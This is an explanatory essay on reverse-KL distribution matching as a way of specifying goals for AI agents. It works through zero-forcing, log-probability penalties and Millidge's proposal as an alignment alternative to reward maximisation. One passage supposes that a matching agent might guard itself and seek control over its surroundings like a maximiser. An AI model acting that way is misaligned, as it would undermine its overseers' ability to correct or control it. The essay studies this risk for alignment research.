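# Zero-forcing in reverse KL: how distribution-matching agents treat outcomes their target calls nearly impossible

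## Goals written as target distributions

Distribution matching is a way of giving an artificial agent a goal. The designer specifies a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and the agent chooses actions so that the resulting outcomes follow that distribution as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning, the more familiar method, uses a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent looks for the actions that earn the highest average reward. Under a reward function, producing the highest-reward outcome more often is always an improvement. A target distribution sets how often each outcome should happen, so an agent can produce a good outcome too often as well as too rarely.

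The designer chooses what counts as an outcome and defines a target distribution, p, over those outcomes. An outcome may be a state of the world, an observation, a piece of text, or a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions). The agent's policy (its rule for acting in each situation) and its environment together produce a second distribution over the same outcomes, the outcome distribution, q, so the agent controls q only in part. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) built a general framework for agents of this kind in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, and they note that the environment may make the target unreachable. The agent then has to approximate the target, which requires a measure of closeness.

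### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure of how two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares log-probabilities. An outcome with probability p(x) has surprisal −log p(x), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of zero, a fair coin landing heads has 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6 nats.

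Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution over its own outcomes:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It runs from zero, when one outcome has all the probability, to log K, when K outcomes share it equally (Kenny, 2025, *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*).

KL divergence averages the difference between two log-probabilities, and there are two ways to take the average:

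Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the agent's distribution is identical to the target and positive otherwise. Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the agent produces it, and forward KL weights it by its probability under the target.

The weighting determines which mistakes make the divergence infinite. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. Reverse KL is infinite if the agent sometimes produces an outcome outside the target's support, however rarely, while forward KL is infinite if the agent never produces some outcome inside that support.

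Work on agents mostly uses reverse KL for a practical reason. Reverse KL averages over the agent's own outcomes, so the agent can estimate it by acting and recording what happens, as Hafner and colleagues point out. Forward KL needs samples from the target, meaning examples of the goal being met, in the right proportions. In machine learning, a training set often provides these examples, and Kenny observes that fitting a model to it by maximum likelihood, the standard method, amounts to minimising forward KL. A designer who wants an agent to do something new usually has no such examples.

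### From a reward to a target

A designer who already has a reward function r can convert it into a target:

p(x) = exp(r(x)/T) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. An outcome whose reward is d higher than another's is exp(d/T) times as probable. The designer picks the temperature T, a positive number that sets how steeply probability rises with reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(r(x)/T) over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to one.

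If three outcomes, left, middle and right, have rewards of 0, −3.9 and 0, the target at T = 1 is (0.495, 0.01, 0.495). Raising T to 2 lifts the middle probability to about 0.066, and lowering T to 0.5 cuts it to about 0.0002. A very high temperature flattens the target towards the uniform distribution, while a very low one leaves almost all the probability on the outcomes with the highest rewards. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a temperature of 0.001, which they describe as common in language-model training. At that temperature, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal outputs e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) times as probable as the other.

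The agent does not need to compute Z, because Z adds the same constant to the reverse KL of every policy and so never changes which policy scores best. But Z must be finite, a condition that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states in its proof of the conversion. If the reward is the number of paperclips in the world and nothing limits that number, the sum that defines Z grows without end, and no target distribution corresponds to the reward.

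The proof concerns an agent that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. If the reference is uniform, minimising reverse KL to exp(r(x)/T)/Z is the same as maximising average reward plus T times the entropy of q.

### The proposal to match instead of maximise

In 2022, Beren Millidge, who had worked on such objectives at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that designers of advanced AI systems use distribution matching instead of argmax, which picks the highest-scoring option. He considered argmax objectives exceptionally bad for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. His standard example was AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward maximiser. His *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes such agents as an optimisation process wrapped around a utility function that no feedback can alter.

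Such an agent chooses whatever scores highest on its function, which is where an error in the function does the most damage. Earlier proposed remedies included satisficing, in which the agent accepts any outcome that is good enough, and quantilisation, in which it picks at random from the best few per cent of its options. Millidge proposed distribution matching as another remedy, for two reasons that he regarded as mathematically equivalent.

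His first reason was that when a reward function rates many outcomes as acceptable, an agent that matches the corresponding target gives all of them a serious chance of occurring. An argmax agent aims only for the highest-rated outcome, which is likely to be an error if the reward function is noisy or learnt. Millidge put this in terms of the typical set, the collection of outcomes that a distribution produces nearly all of the time. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is what an agent maximising probability would produce. Yet that sequence almost never occurs. Nearly all real sequences have around 60 heads, and so would those produced by an agent matching the distribution.

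The second reason was entropy regularisation, which means that a matching agent pursues reward while also keeping its outcomes as varied as it can. Millidge thought this made agents more robust, because many feared AI catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very low entropy. He left open which measure of mismatch to minimise, but his argument depends on that choice, because only the reverse of the two directions of KL yields reward plus entropy.

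An earlier simulation shows the effect he was counting on. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) gave an optimiser a target, which they call a "desire distribution", made of two bell curves centred on 1 and 4. (They print the reward conversion with a minus sign, but it should be a plus, because they explain that the most rewarding observation is the most desired.) When the optimiser maximised the average log-probability under the target, its predicted outcomes shrank to a very sharp spike at the target's highest point. When it minimised reverse KL, its predicted outcomes matched both curves almost exactly.

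If the target gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a matching agent takes the second option one time in ten, while a maximiser never does. Human subjects often behave like the matching agent in choice experiments. Millidge and colleagues grant that matching earns less reward on simple, unchanging tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for this in complicated ones.

How much moderation a designer gets depends on the temperature and on the definition of an outcome. Suppose a factory can make at most a million paperclips, each worth one unit of reward, the temperature T is 10, and the outcome is the number of paperclips. The target then places more than 99.99 per cent of its probability within 100 paperclips of the maximum, and an agent that matched it perfectly would be hard to tell from a maximiser. Millidge and colleagues noted in 2021 that matching and maximising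 coincide once the target is sharply peaked. The result in the factory example could look quite different if outcomes were complete physical arrangements of the world, because far more arrangements contain few paperclips than contain a million. That seems to be the sense in which Millidge's paperclip universe has low entropy.

Active inference, a neuroscience theory of agents that act to make preferred observations likely, also expresses goals as target distributions. Kenny describes an organism that predicts its future sensations will follow the distribution that is normal for it, and then acts to make the prediction come true. This account has no separate rewards or utilities. Hafner and colleagues credit active inference with the idea of expressing preferences as a probabilistic model. They also concede that KL minimisation can trivially describe any system that has settled into stable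 behaviour, if one takes the system's actual distribution as its target. Calling an agent a distribution matcher therefore predicts nothing unless the target is specified independently of what the agent does.

### Zero-forcing and mode-seeking

When an agent cannot match its target exactly, its behaviour depends on which direction of KL it minimises. For example, an agent might have the target (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) over left, middle and right, but only two available policies. One always goes left, and the other is uniform, choosing each outcome a third of the time. Neither matches the target well, because the first never goes right and the second goes to the middle about 33 times as often as the target specifies.

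For "always left", reverse KL has a single term, log(1/0.495), or 0.70 nats. For "uniform", left and right contribute −0.13 nats each and the middle contributes 1.17, for a total of 0.91. An agent that minimises reverse KL therefore always goes left. An agent that minimises forward KL chooses "uniform", which scores 0.36, because "always left" never produces two outcomes that have positive probability under the target and so scores infinity. The table adds two policies that the agent in the example does not have.

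| Policy | Left, middle, right | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | infinite |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Left or right by coin toss | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.01 | infinite |
| The target itself | 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls reverse KL zero-forcing because p(x) = 0 forces q(x) = 0. The term also covers the weaker pressure to remove probability from outcomes whose target probability is small but positive, which is what rules out "uniform" here. If left and right have equal target probabilities, the two policies tie when the middle's target probability is 1/55, or about 0.018. Below that the agent goes left, and above it the agent prefers "uniform". Changing only the temperature, to T = 2, gives the middle a probability of 0.066, and the agent switches to "uniform",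 which has a divergence of 0.31 nats compared with 0.76 for going left.

Mode-seeking is different from zero-forcing. A mode is a region of high probability, and this target has two, left and right. A mode-seeking agent settles on one mode and neglects the rest, as "always left" does. Zero-forcing does not require this. The coin-toss policy never goes to the middle, yet it covers both modes and scores 0.01 nats. The agent in the example neglects the right only because it has no policy that reaches both sides and avoids the middle. If every distribution were available, both directions of KL would select the target itself, including the small probability it gives the middle. GX-Chen and colleagues make the general point that the familiar contrast between mode-seeking reverse KL and mass-covering forward KL holds when the available distributions are too limited to fit the target, but need not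 hold when they are flexible.

Reverse KL penalizes collapse to a single mode, by 0.70 nats in the example, though some accounts suggest otherwise. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns the training of diffusion models, says that a policy "can collapse to a single mode without penalty" under reverse KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) more accurately describes reverse KL as a penalty only where the model places probability. The neglected right side adds nothing to the sum, but its missing probability has moved to the left side, which now has twice its target share, and the penalty arises there.

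Minka works through a case in which the restriction comes from a lack of coordination. Two binary variables must always agree, with probability 1/4 that both are 0 and 3/4 that both are 1. The approximation has to treat them as independent, as if two robots had to act without communicating. Minimising reverse KL puts all the probability on both being 1. Minimising forward KL preserves each variable's own frequencies, and so gives 3/8 of the probability to mismatched pairs, which the target excludes. Minka concludes that neither approximation is inherently better, because the choice depends on which properties of the target one cares about. An agent that acted on the forward KL approximation would, 3/8 of the time, do something its designer had ruled out. In many applications, a designer would gladly accept some mode-seeking to avoid that.

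Real agents are nearly always in the restricted position, because their environment and their own limits rule out most distributions. This leaves it unclear whether Millidge's remedy works. A matching agent has a reason to be calmer than a maximiser, because it gains nothing further once its outcomes match the target. But the logarithm in reverse KL also makes it averse to outcomes that are improbable under the target, and this aversion grows without limit as their target probability falls. An agent with a strong enough aversion might guard itself and seek control over its surroundings much as a maximiser would.

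## What reverse KL charges for an improbable outcome

The aversion comes from one of the two parts into which reverse KL divides. Minimising a divergence is the same as maximising its negative, so the derivation can start there:

−KL(q||p) = −Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

= Σ q(x) log p(x) − Σ q(x) log q(x)

= E_q[log p(x)] + H(q)

The second line splits the log of the ratio into a difference of two logs. In the third line, E_q is the average over the outcomes the agent produces, and the remaining sum is the entropy of those outcomes.

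The first part has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, with log p(x) as the reward. The entropy term is not a reward of this kind, because it depends on the agent's whole distribution and not on any single outcome. The same derivation appears as a lemma in *f-Policy Gradients* (2023), which concerns agents trained to reach goals. (The paper labels this direction of KL "fkl", for forward KL, although the agent's own outcomes do the averaging.)

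One can also split the entropy term across individual outcomes. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) writes the objective as the average of log p(s) − log q(s) over the states an agent visits. The −log q(s) term gives the agent a bonus for reaching states it rarely visits. The agent does not know exactly how often it visits each state, so the method estimates these frequencies by fitting a second model to the states it has visited.

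In the earlier example, the target over left, middle and right was (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), which gives log-probability rewards of −0.70, −4.61 and −0.70. "Always left" has an average reward of −0.70 and no entropy, so its total is −0.70. "Uniform" has an average reward of −2.00, and entropy adds 1.10, for a total of −0.91 (calculated from unrounded values). These totals are the earlier divergences of 0.70 and 0.91 nats with the sign reversed. "Always left" is ahead by 1.30 nats on reward alone, but including entropy reduces the gap to 0.20.

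### How quickly the charge grows

For discrete outcomes, log p(x) is never above zero because no probability exceeds one. It equals zero only for an outcome that the target makes certain. Every other outcome incurs a penalty of −log p(x), its surprisal under the target, and this penalty has no upper limit. Ortega and Braun (2009) worked out the properties of rewards of this form in *A conversion between utility and information* and gave their range as minus infinity to zero.

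The penalty rises slowly, however, by 2.3 nats each time the target probability falls by a factor of ten. The last column of the table shows what probability of each outcome has the same expected penalty as getting a one-in-a-thousand outcome for sure, if the agent otherwise gets an outcome with no penalty. This comparison leaves out the entropy term.

| Target probability | Charge (nats) | Risk that costs 6.9 nats on average |
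|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 6.9 | 100% |
| 10^-6 | 13.8 | 50% |
| 10^-9 | 20.7 | 33% |
| 10^-100 | 230 | 3% |
| 10^-1000 | 2,303 | 0.3% |

The penalty for an outcome with target probability 10^-100 is only 33 times the penalty for one with probability 10^-3, though a designer who writes 10^-100 presumably means "never". An agent that counted only log-probability reward would rather take a 2 per cent risk of the first outcome than face the second with certainty. The penalty has no upper limit, but a designer who wants extreme caution about a single event has to give it an extremely small probability.

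A large penalty also doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Suppose the target is a distribution over texts, and the average word has a target probability of one in ten given the words before it. An ordinary text of 100 words then has a probability of about 10^-100 and a penalty of 230 nats. The agent has no reason to avoid it, because every other text of that length has about the same penalty. The agent's aversion to an outcome depends on how its penalty compares with those of the other outcomes the agent could bring about.

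### Continuous outcomes

Many targets describe continuous quantities, such as temperature or position, and assign each value a probability density instead of a probability. A density can exceed one, so its logarithm can be positive. For example, a Gaussian (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, and a log-density of 1.4. The log-density also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and so lowers every reward by 4.6 nats.

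This has no effect on behaviour. The probability of landing within a tiny interval of width dx around x is about p(x)dx, so the penalty is −log p(x) − log dx. The −log dx term grows without limit as the interval shrinks, but it is the same for every x, so it cancels in every comparison. It also cancels in the KL divergence, because the agent's own density carries the same term. For a density, then, zero is no longer the best possible reward, but differences between rewards mean the same as before.

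For a Gaussian target with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-density is:

log p(x) = −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) − log( σ√(2π) )

Only the first term varies with x, and it grows as the square of the distance from the mean. If a heating system's target has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, the penalty is 0.5 nats higher for a room at 21°C than for one at 20°C. The difference is 4.5 nats at 23°C, 50 nats at 30°C, and 5,000 nats if a fire heats the room to 120°C.

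The penalty grows quickly because Gaussian probabilities fall so fast away from the mean, not because the logarithm is any steeper here than in the table. A designer who picks a Gaussian out of habit may not have meant to specify such a rapid fall. Under a Cauchy distribution of the same width, which is also symmetrical but has much heavier tails, the penalty for the fire would be 9.2 nats larger than the penalty for the ideal temperature.

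### Charges that add over time

Repetition can make charges far larger. If the outcome is a whole trajectory and the target rates each time step separately, the trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities for the steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(s₁, …, s_N) = log p(s₁) + … + log p(s_N)

An agent that spends 1,000 steps in a state with a target probability of 10^-9 per step therefore incurs a penalty of 1,000 times 20.7, or about 20,700 nats. The whole trajectory has a target probability of 10^-9000. Few designers would specify such a number directly, but it results from multiplying a reasonable-looking per-step probability over 1,000 steps.

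*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) carries out this calculation for an agent that learns to copy an expert. The target is the expert's trajectory distribution, which multiplies the environment's transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) by an exponentiated reward at each step. The agent's own trajectory distribution contains the same transition probabilities, so they cancel in log(q/p), leaving the log-probability of each chosen action minus the reward, summed over steps. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the agent for its choices and not for the environment's randomness, but only because the target contains the environment's true dynamics. If the target had different dynamics, reverse KL would also penalize the agent for events it did not choose.

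Penalties add up differently when the target's probabilities depend on history. A trajectory's probability is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Ortega and Braun define additivity in this conditional form, and they point out that two cups of coffee need not earn twice the reward of one, because the reward for the second depends on having already had the first. Suppose a target gives a probability of 10^-9 to entering some state but makes staying there nearly certain. A thousand steps in the state then incur a total penalty of about 20.7 nats. If the target instead gave each of those steps a probability of 10^-9 regardless of history, the penalty would be a thousand times larger, even though the designer may have had the same event in mind.

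The penalty is even smaller if the target describes how often the agent should visit each state, as in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. The log-probability reward is then an average over visited states, not a total. If an agent spends 1,000 of its 100,000 steps in a state with target probability 10^-9, those steps add a penalty of 0.2 nats.

Over an infinite horizon, the total reward usually diverges. If the target is an endless series of fair coin tosses, each toss lowers the reward by 0.69 nats, so even a typical sequence has a reward of minus infinity. Ortega and Braun avoid this by defining the utility of a sequence as its average reward per step. Reinforcement learning more often uses a discount factor, which gives each step slightly less weight than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, staying forever in the 10^-9 state lowers the total reward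 by about 2,070 nats.

### When the aversion has a limit

All these penalties come from probabilities that someone wrote down directly. If the designer instead converts a reward function into a target at temperature T, the log-probabilities of two outcomes differ by the gap between their rewards divided by T. If every reward lies in an interval of width R, the log-probabilities differ by at most R/T nats. Rewards are commonly bounded in this way. For example, *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) sets a fixed minimum and maximum reward when it presents the standard theory of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

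With R = 1 and T = 1, the worst outcome is 37 per cent as probable as the best, so its penalty is only one nat larger. Making the worst outcome a billion times less probable than the best would require a temperature below 0.05. At the language-model temperature of 0.001 mentioned earlier, the difference in penalty can reach 1,000 nats.

Multiplying a gap in log probability, measured in nats, by T converts it back into reward, so the worst outcome is at most R worse than the best, as in the original reward function. The conversion uses an exponential to turn low rewards into low probabilities, and the logarithm in reverse KL recovers those rewards. Converting a reward into a target therefore adds no aversion that the reward lacked, although a lower temperature gives the penalty more weight relative to the entropy term. An unexpectedly steep aversion must come from another source, such as a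 probability chosen by hand or a Gaussian chosen for convenience.

The aversion can be unlimited only if at least one of the assumptions behind R/T fails. The reward may have no lower limit, as with the squared distance in a Gaussian target. The temperature may tend to zero. The horizon may be endless and undiscounted, since N steps with rewards of width R then allow a gap of N × R/T. The target may also contain exact zeros, which no finite reward can produce. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) excludes zeros by assuming that the reference policy gives every feasible action a positive probability. Under that assumption, it shows that minimising the reverse KL from an agent's policy to the reference policy amounts to maximising the reference policy's log-probabilities plus entropy.

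A target can also get zeros from its base distribution. *f-IRL* (2020), which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, writes the target over trajectories as p₀(τ)exp(r(τ)/T)/Z, where p₀(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the environment's dynamics. The R/T limit then applies to the ratio between target and base. If the base gives an outcome zero probability, so does the target, however high the outcome's reward.

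A penalty with no upper limit can make expected reward undefined even when the penalty is finite for every outcome. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. He showed that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is undefined, though he described one of his assumptions as perhaps "not-so-plausible". A log-probability reward without a lower limit is also unbounded, so an agent of this kind with such a reward might be unable to rank its policies.

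### Ortega and Braun's conversion law

The logarithm in the KL divergence can be derived from requirements on reward. Millidge's *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022) relies on what he calls a "well-known duality" between reward and probability. Ortega and Braun had derived a version of this duality by asking which reward function could express the preferences implied by a probability distribution. They required that the reward be a real number, that the reward for two events together equal the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first, and that a more probable event have a higher reward.

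Only the logarithm, multiplied by a positive constant, satisfies all three. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, prove a slightly more general form. They imagine n events, each with probability p given the ones before it. The joint probability is pⁿ, so additivity requires f(pⁿ) = n f(p), where f is the unknown function from probability to utility. (This leaves out a constant that they carry along.) For any second probability p′ smaller than p, they then show that the ratios log p / log p′ and f(p) / f(p′) both lie between m/n and (m + 1)/n for some whole number m. As n grows, this gap closes, so the two ratios must be equal. The result is:

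U(x) = α log P(x) + β

Here α is a positive constant called the temperature, and β is arbitrary. Solving for P(x) gives the Boltzmann conversion from reward to target, with α in place of T. A later version, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), drops β and applies the law to differences in utility, on the grounds that absolute levels have no meaning.

The 2010 paper also defines free utility, which is expected utility plus α times entropy, and proves that P is the distribution that maximises it. Substituting the conversion law shows that free utility equals β minus α times KL(q||P), so it is highest when q equals P. This is the decomposition at the start of this section, expressed in units of utility. Ortega and Braun interpret the entropy term as reflecting the resources needed to make a decision. Picking the single best option takes resources, so an agent that has to limit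 their use settles for a spread of good options. The term disappears as α approaches zero.

The law depends on its requirements, and a designer may not share them. Ortega and Braun start from a system's behaviour and assume that it produces some events more often because they are more desirable. A designer who works in the opposite direction has to choose probabilities whose logarithms express how bad outcomes are, which is not how people normally use probabilities. If the designer thinks a disaster is a million times worse than an outcome with a target probability of 10^-3, the disaster's penalty has to be 6.9 million nats, which requires a target probability of about 10^-3,000,000. A designer who writes 10^-9 because the disaster "should almost never happen" makes it only three times as bad as the 10^-3 outcome.

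### Wentworth's description lengths

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar result through data compression theory in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code uses short descriptions for common messages and long ones for rare messages, as Morse code does with "e" and "q". In a code designed for a distribution p, the ideal description of outcome x is −log₂ p(x) bits long, so an outcome with a probability of 10^-9 takes about 30 bits. This length is the reverse KL penalty for an improbable outcome, measured in bits instead of nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

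Wentworth defines optimising a system as changing it so that its state takes fewer bits to describe, on average, in a code fixed beforehand. In his example, the code is designed for a world that probably contains a house. A pile of lumber takes many bits to describe in this code and a finished house takes few, so building the house shortens the description.

To connect this with utility, he applies the Boltzmann conversion to any utility function u, with any positive constant α in place of 1/T. The description length in nats is then log Z − αu(x), so shortening the average description is the same as raising the average utility. Conversely, any target distribution p defines a utility function, log p(x). In the comments, mattmacdermott pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains the same quantity. Friston scores a policy partly by the average log-probability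 of its observations under a preference distribution, which he often builds by exponentiating a utility function.

### Whether matching is maximisation in disguise

These results might suggest that Millidge's contrast between matching and maximising is empty, because every reward function corresponds to a target and every target to a reward function. But Wentworth's quantity is not reverse KL. The average description length is the cross-entropy, −E_q[log p(x)], and rearranging the decomposition gives:

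−E_q[log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q||p)

An agent that minimises description length therefore reduces both the divergence from the target and the entropy of its own outcomes, while a matching agent reduces only the divergence. The table compares three ways of behaving under the earlier target, which gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Behaviour | Average charge (nats) | Entropy | Reverse KL |
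|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| First option 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Each option half the time | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The maximiser's behaviour (first row) has the lowest average charge, and the matcher's (second row) has the lowest reverse KL. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that an agent with full control would produce the best outcome with certainty, so only the entropy part matters. Wentworth replied that the KL part still determines which outcome the agent picks, but he agreed that the agent does not balance the two parts.

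Ortega and Braun found a similar pattern in 2009, when they calculated the reward an agent would receive in a given environment if its only reward were log-probability. Randomness in the agent's actions directly reduced this reward, and they noted that less random policies often do better. *TMPO* describes reward maximisation in image generation as a form of reverse KL minimisation, but this is accurate only for methods that keep the entropy term.

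Minimising reverse KL and maximising expected utility coincide when the agent cannot change the entropy of its outcomes. Wentworth suggests that thermodynamics might sometimes make this true, and gives a construction that makes it true in general. Suppose the agent chooses whether a coin or a die decides some outcome. We can redefine the outcome as a larger record in which the coin is always tossed and the die always rolled, with the target uniform over their results. The total entropy is then the same whichever the agent chooses, so minimising reverse KL over the larger record is equivalent to maximising expected utility over the original outcome. Edouard Harris worked through the construction formally in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it.

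The construction weakens Millidge's proposal more than the equivalence does, because it shows that the choice of what counts as an outcome can cancel the entropy term. An agent that matches a distribution over a detailed record of the world, including every random event that influenced its decision, may act just like a maximiser with respect to the one feature its designer cares about.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change what a maximiser does, which is why any α works in Wentworth's proof. But it can greatly change what a matcher does. A reader called localdeity imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which a random quarter have a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1. A maximiser with full control avoids the bad quarter completely, while a matcher at a temperature of 1 spends 11 per cent of its time there. If the bad states have a utility of −100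 instead, the maximiser behaves as before, but the matcher practically never enters them.

The equivalence also needs a condition that Wentworth's post left out, as Leon Lang noted in a later review. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, had raised the problem in the comments. Goals such as "as many paperclips as possible" have no best outcome, but any code has a shortest description, and therefore a best outcome, because no description can be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that more paperclips need a bigger world. A world with room for ten might take 100 bits to describe before optimisation, and one with room for 10^100 might take 10^101 bits, so the description is always long enough to shorten as much as needed.

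Wentworth himself answered that the problem disappears if the number of possible outcomes is finite and no utility is infinite. In an infinite world, very negative utilities are not a problem, because they only produce probabilities close to zero. But Z must again be finite, and this can fail even if no outcome is especially good. If every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, Z is infinite because it adds the same positive number infinitely many times. Ortega and Braun overlooked this case in their 2009 paper. In its second theorem, they claimed to convert any scale of desirability with an upper limit, over any countable set of outcomes, but the conversion uses the same sum. In their 2010 paper, they assumed that the set of outcomes is finite.

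The finiteness condition also limits the agent's aversion to improbable outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes and the target gives each a nonzero probability, no outcome carries a larger penalty than the least probable one.

For cases where Z is infinite, Wentworth proposed using the unnormalised weights exp(αu(x)) and counting only how many more or fewer bits one outcome takes than another. These comparisons are all a maximiser needs, but a matcher cannot use the weights as a target, because they do not add up to one and no behaviour can reproduce them. Reward plus entropy then has no maximum in either paperclip example. The agent can always improve its score by making more paperclips in the first, or by spreading its outcomes over a wider range of numbers in the second, so it never reaches the satiation that was supposed to make a matching agent calmer than a maximiser.

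## How the entropy term limits the aversion

Satiation is possible only because reverse KL includes the entropy term. Comparing two agents with the same target p shows the term's effect. One maximises only the average log-probability reward, E_q[log p]. The other minimises the full reverse KL, so it also gains from the entropy of its outcomes.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge and colleagues call the first agent's goal an evidence objective and the second agent's a divergence objective. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability it gives the data. An agent with an evidence objective tries to bring about outcomes to which the target, treated as a model, gives high probability. The average log of this probability is Wentworth's average description length with the sign reversed, so the two objectives differ only by the entropy of the agent's outcomes.

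Millidge and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude from this difference that an evidence objective keeps the possible futures as narrow as it can. Under the earlier target of (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), always going left and tossing a coin between left and right both have an average log-probability of −0.70, so an evidence agent has no reason to prefer the narrower behaviour. It narrows its outcomes when their target probabilities differ, because it then gains by moving all its probability to the outcome with the highest target probability.

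In the earlier simulation, the two bell curves had variances of 1 and 0.4. If they had equal weight, the log-density at the narrower curve's peak was only about 0.47 nats higher than at the other's. This small difference was enough to make the optimiser abandon the lower curve under the evidence objective. The divergence objective was easier to satisfy because the optimiser could adjust the means and variances of two bell curves of its own, with no environment to constrain it, and so could match the target exactly.

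Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus for actions instead of outcomes. Millidge and colleagues derive these methods from an evidence objective and argue that the bonus produces only random exploration. The bonus also doesn't make outcomes match a target. Suppose the target is an even split between left and right, but ten of the agent's actions lead left and only one leads right. An agent that maximises log-probability plus the entropy of its actions uses all eleven equally, so it goes left 91 per cent of the time.

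The distinction between evidence and divergence objectives also matters to some alignment researchers. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* adopts the working hypothesis that an artificial general intelligence must not maximise any function of the state or trajectory of the world. This rule might still allow constrained forms of maximising entropy or minimising free energy, since these quantities are functions of a probability distribution. It would therefore exclude evidence objectives but might permit divergence objectives.

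### A single bad event

Suppose the target gives a bad event probability d, and the agent produces it with probability a. If everything else counts as one other outcome, reverse KL is:

KL = a ln(a/d) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a) / (1 − d) )

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the same formula for two Bernoulli (two-outcome) distributions. If the target gives an event probability d = 10^-9 and the agent produces it with probability a = 0.01, the divergence is 0.151 nats. If a falls to 0.001, the divergence falls to 0.0128 nats. The average log-probability penalties are higher, at 0.207 and 0.0207 nats, because the divergence subtracts the entropy of the agent's outcomes from them.

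Most targets cover more than two outcomes, and the formula is then a lower bound. To see why, divide the outcomes into those that belong to the bad event and the rest. For an outcome x in the bad event, q(x) is a times q(x|bad), the probability of x given that the event happens, and p(x) is d times p(x|bad). Therefore:

log( q(x) / p(x) ) = log(a/d) + log( q(x|bad) / p(x|bad) )

The other group splits in the same way. Averaging over all outcomes gives the two-outcome formula plus a × KL_bad + (1 − a) × KL_rest, where KL_bad and KL_rest measure how far the agent's relative frequencies within each group depart from the target's. Neither can be negative, so the total is never below the two-outcome formula, and it equals that formula when the agent matches the target's proportions within both groups.

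The policy "always left" shows how much the extra terms can matter. If going to the middle is the bad event, this policy avoids it completely, and the two-outcome formula gives 0.01 nats. The other 0.69 nats of its divergence come from never going right.

A designer can also use the lower bound to infer a limit on risk from the total divergence. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) proves that a is at most 2(d + KL). An agent within 0.01 nats of its target can therefore produce the event at most about 2 per cent of the time. For d = 10^-9, the exact formula lowers this limit to about 0.08 per cent. But the designer has to know the divergence accurately, and an estimate from 1,000 recorded outcomes could easily miss an event that happens once in 10,000.

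### The value of a further precaution

The derivative of the two-outcome formula gives the value of a small further reduction in a. Differentiating the two terms also produces a 1 and a −1, which cancel, leaving:

ln(a/d) − ln( (1 − a) / (1 − d) ) = logit(a) − logit(d)

Here logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)) is the log-odds of the event. At a = 0.01, the derivative is 16.1 nats per unit of probability, so lowering the risk by another 0.0001 is worth about 0.0016 nats. For the evidence agent, the derivative stays at −logit(d), or about 20.7, down to a = 0.

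| Actual probability, a | Reverse KL (nats) | Value per unit of risk removed: matching agent | Value per unit of risk removed: evidence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.151 | 16.1 | 20.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0128 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| 10^-6 | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| 10^-9 | 0 | 0 | 20.7 |
| 10^-10 | 6.7 × 10^-10 | −2.3 | 20.7 |

The two agents differ little at the levels of risk most machines face. When the risk d is 1 per cent, the matching agent has 78 per cent of the evidence agent's incentive to reduce it, and at one in a thousand it still has two-thirds. Each tenfold fall in d removes only 2.3 nats from the incentive, so the aversion fades slowly even when d is very small.

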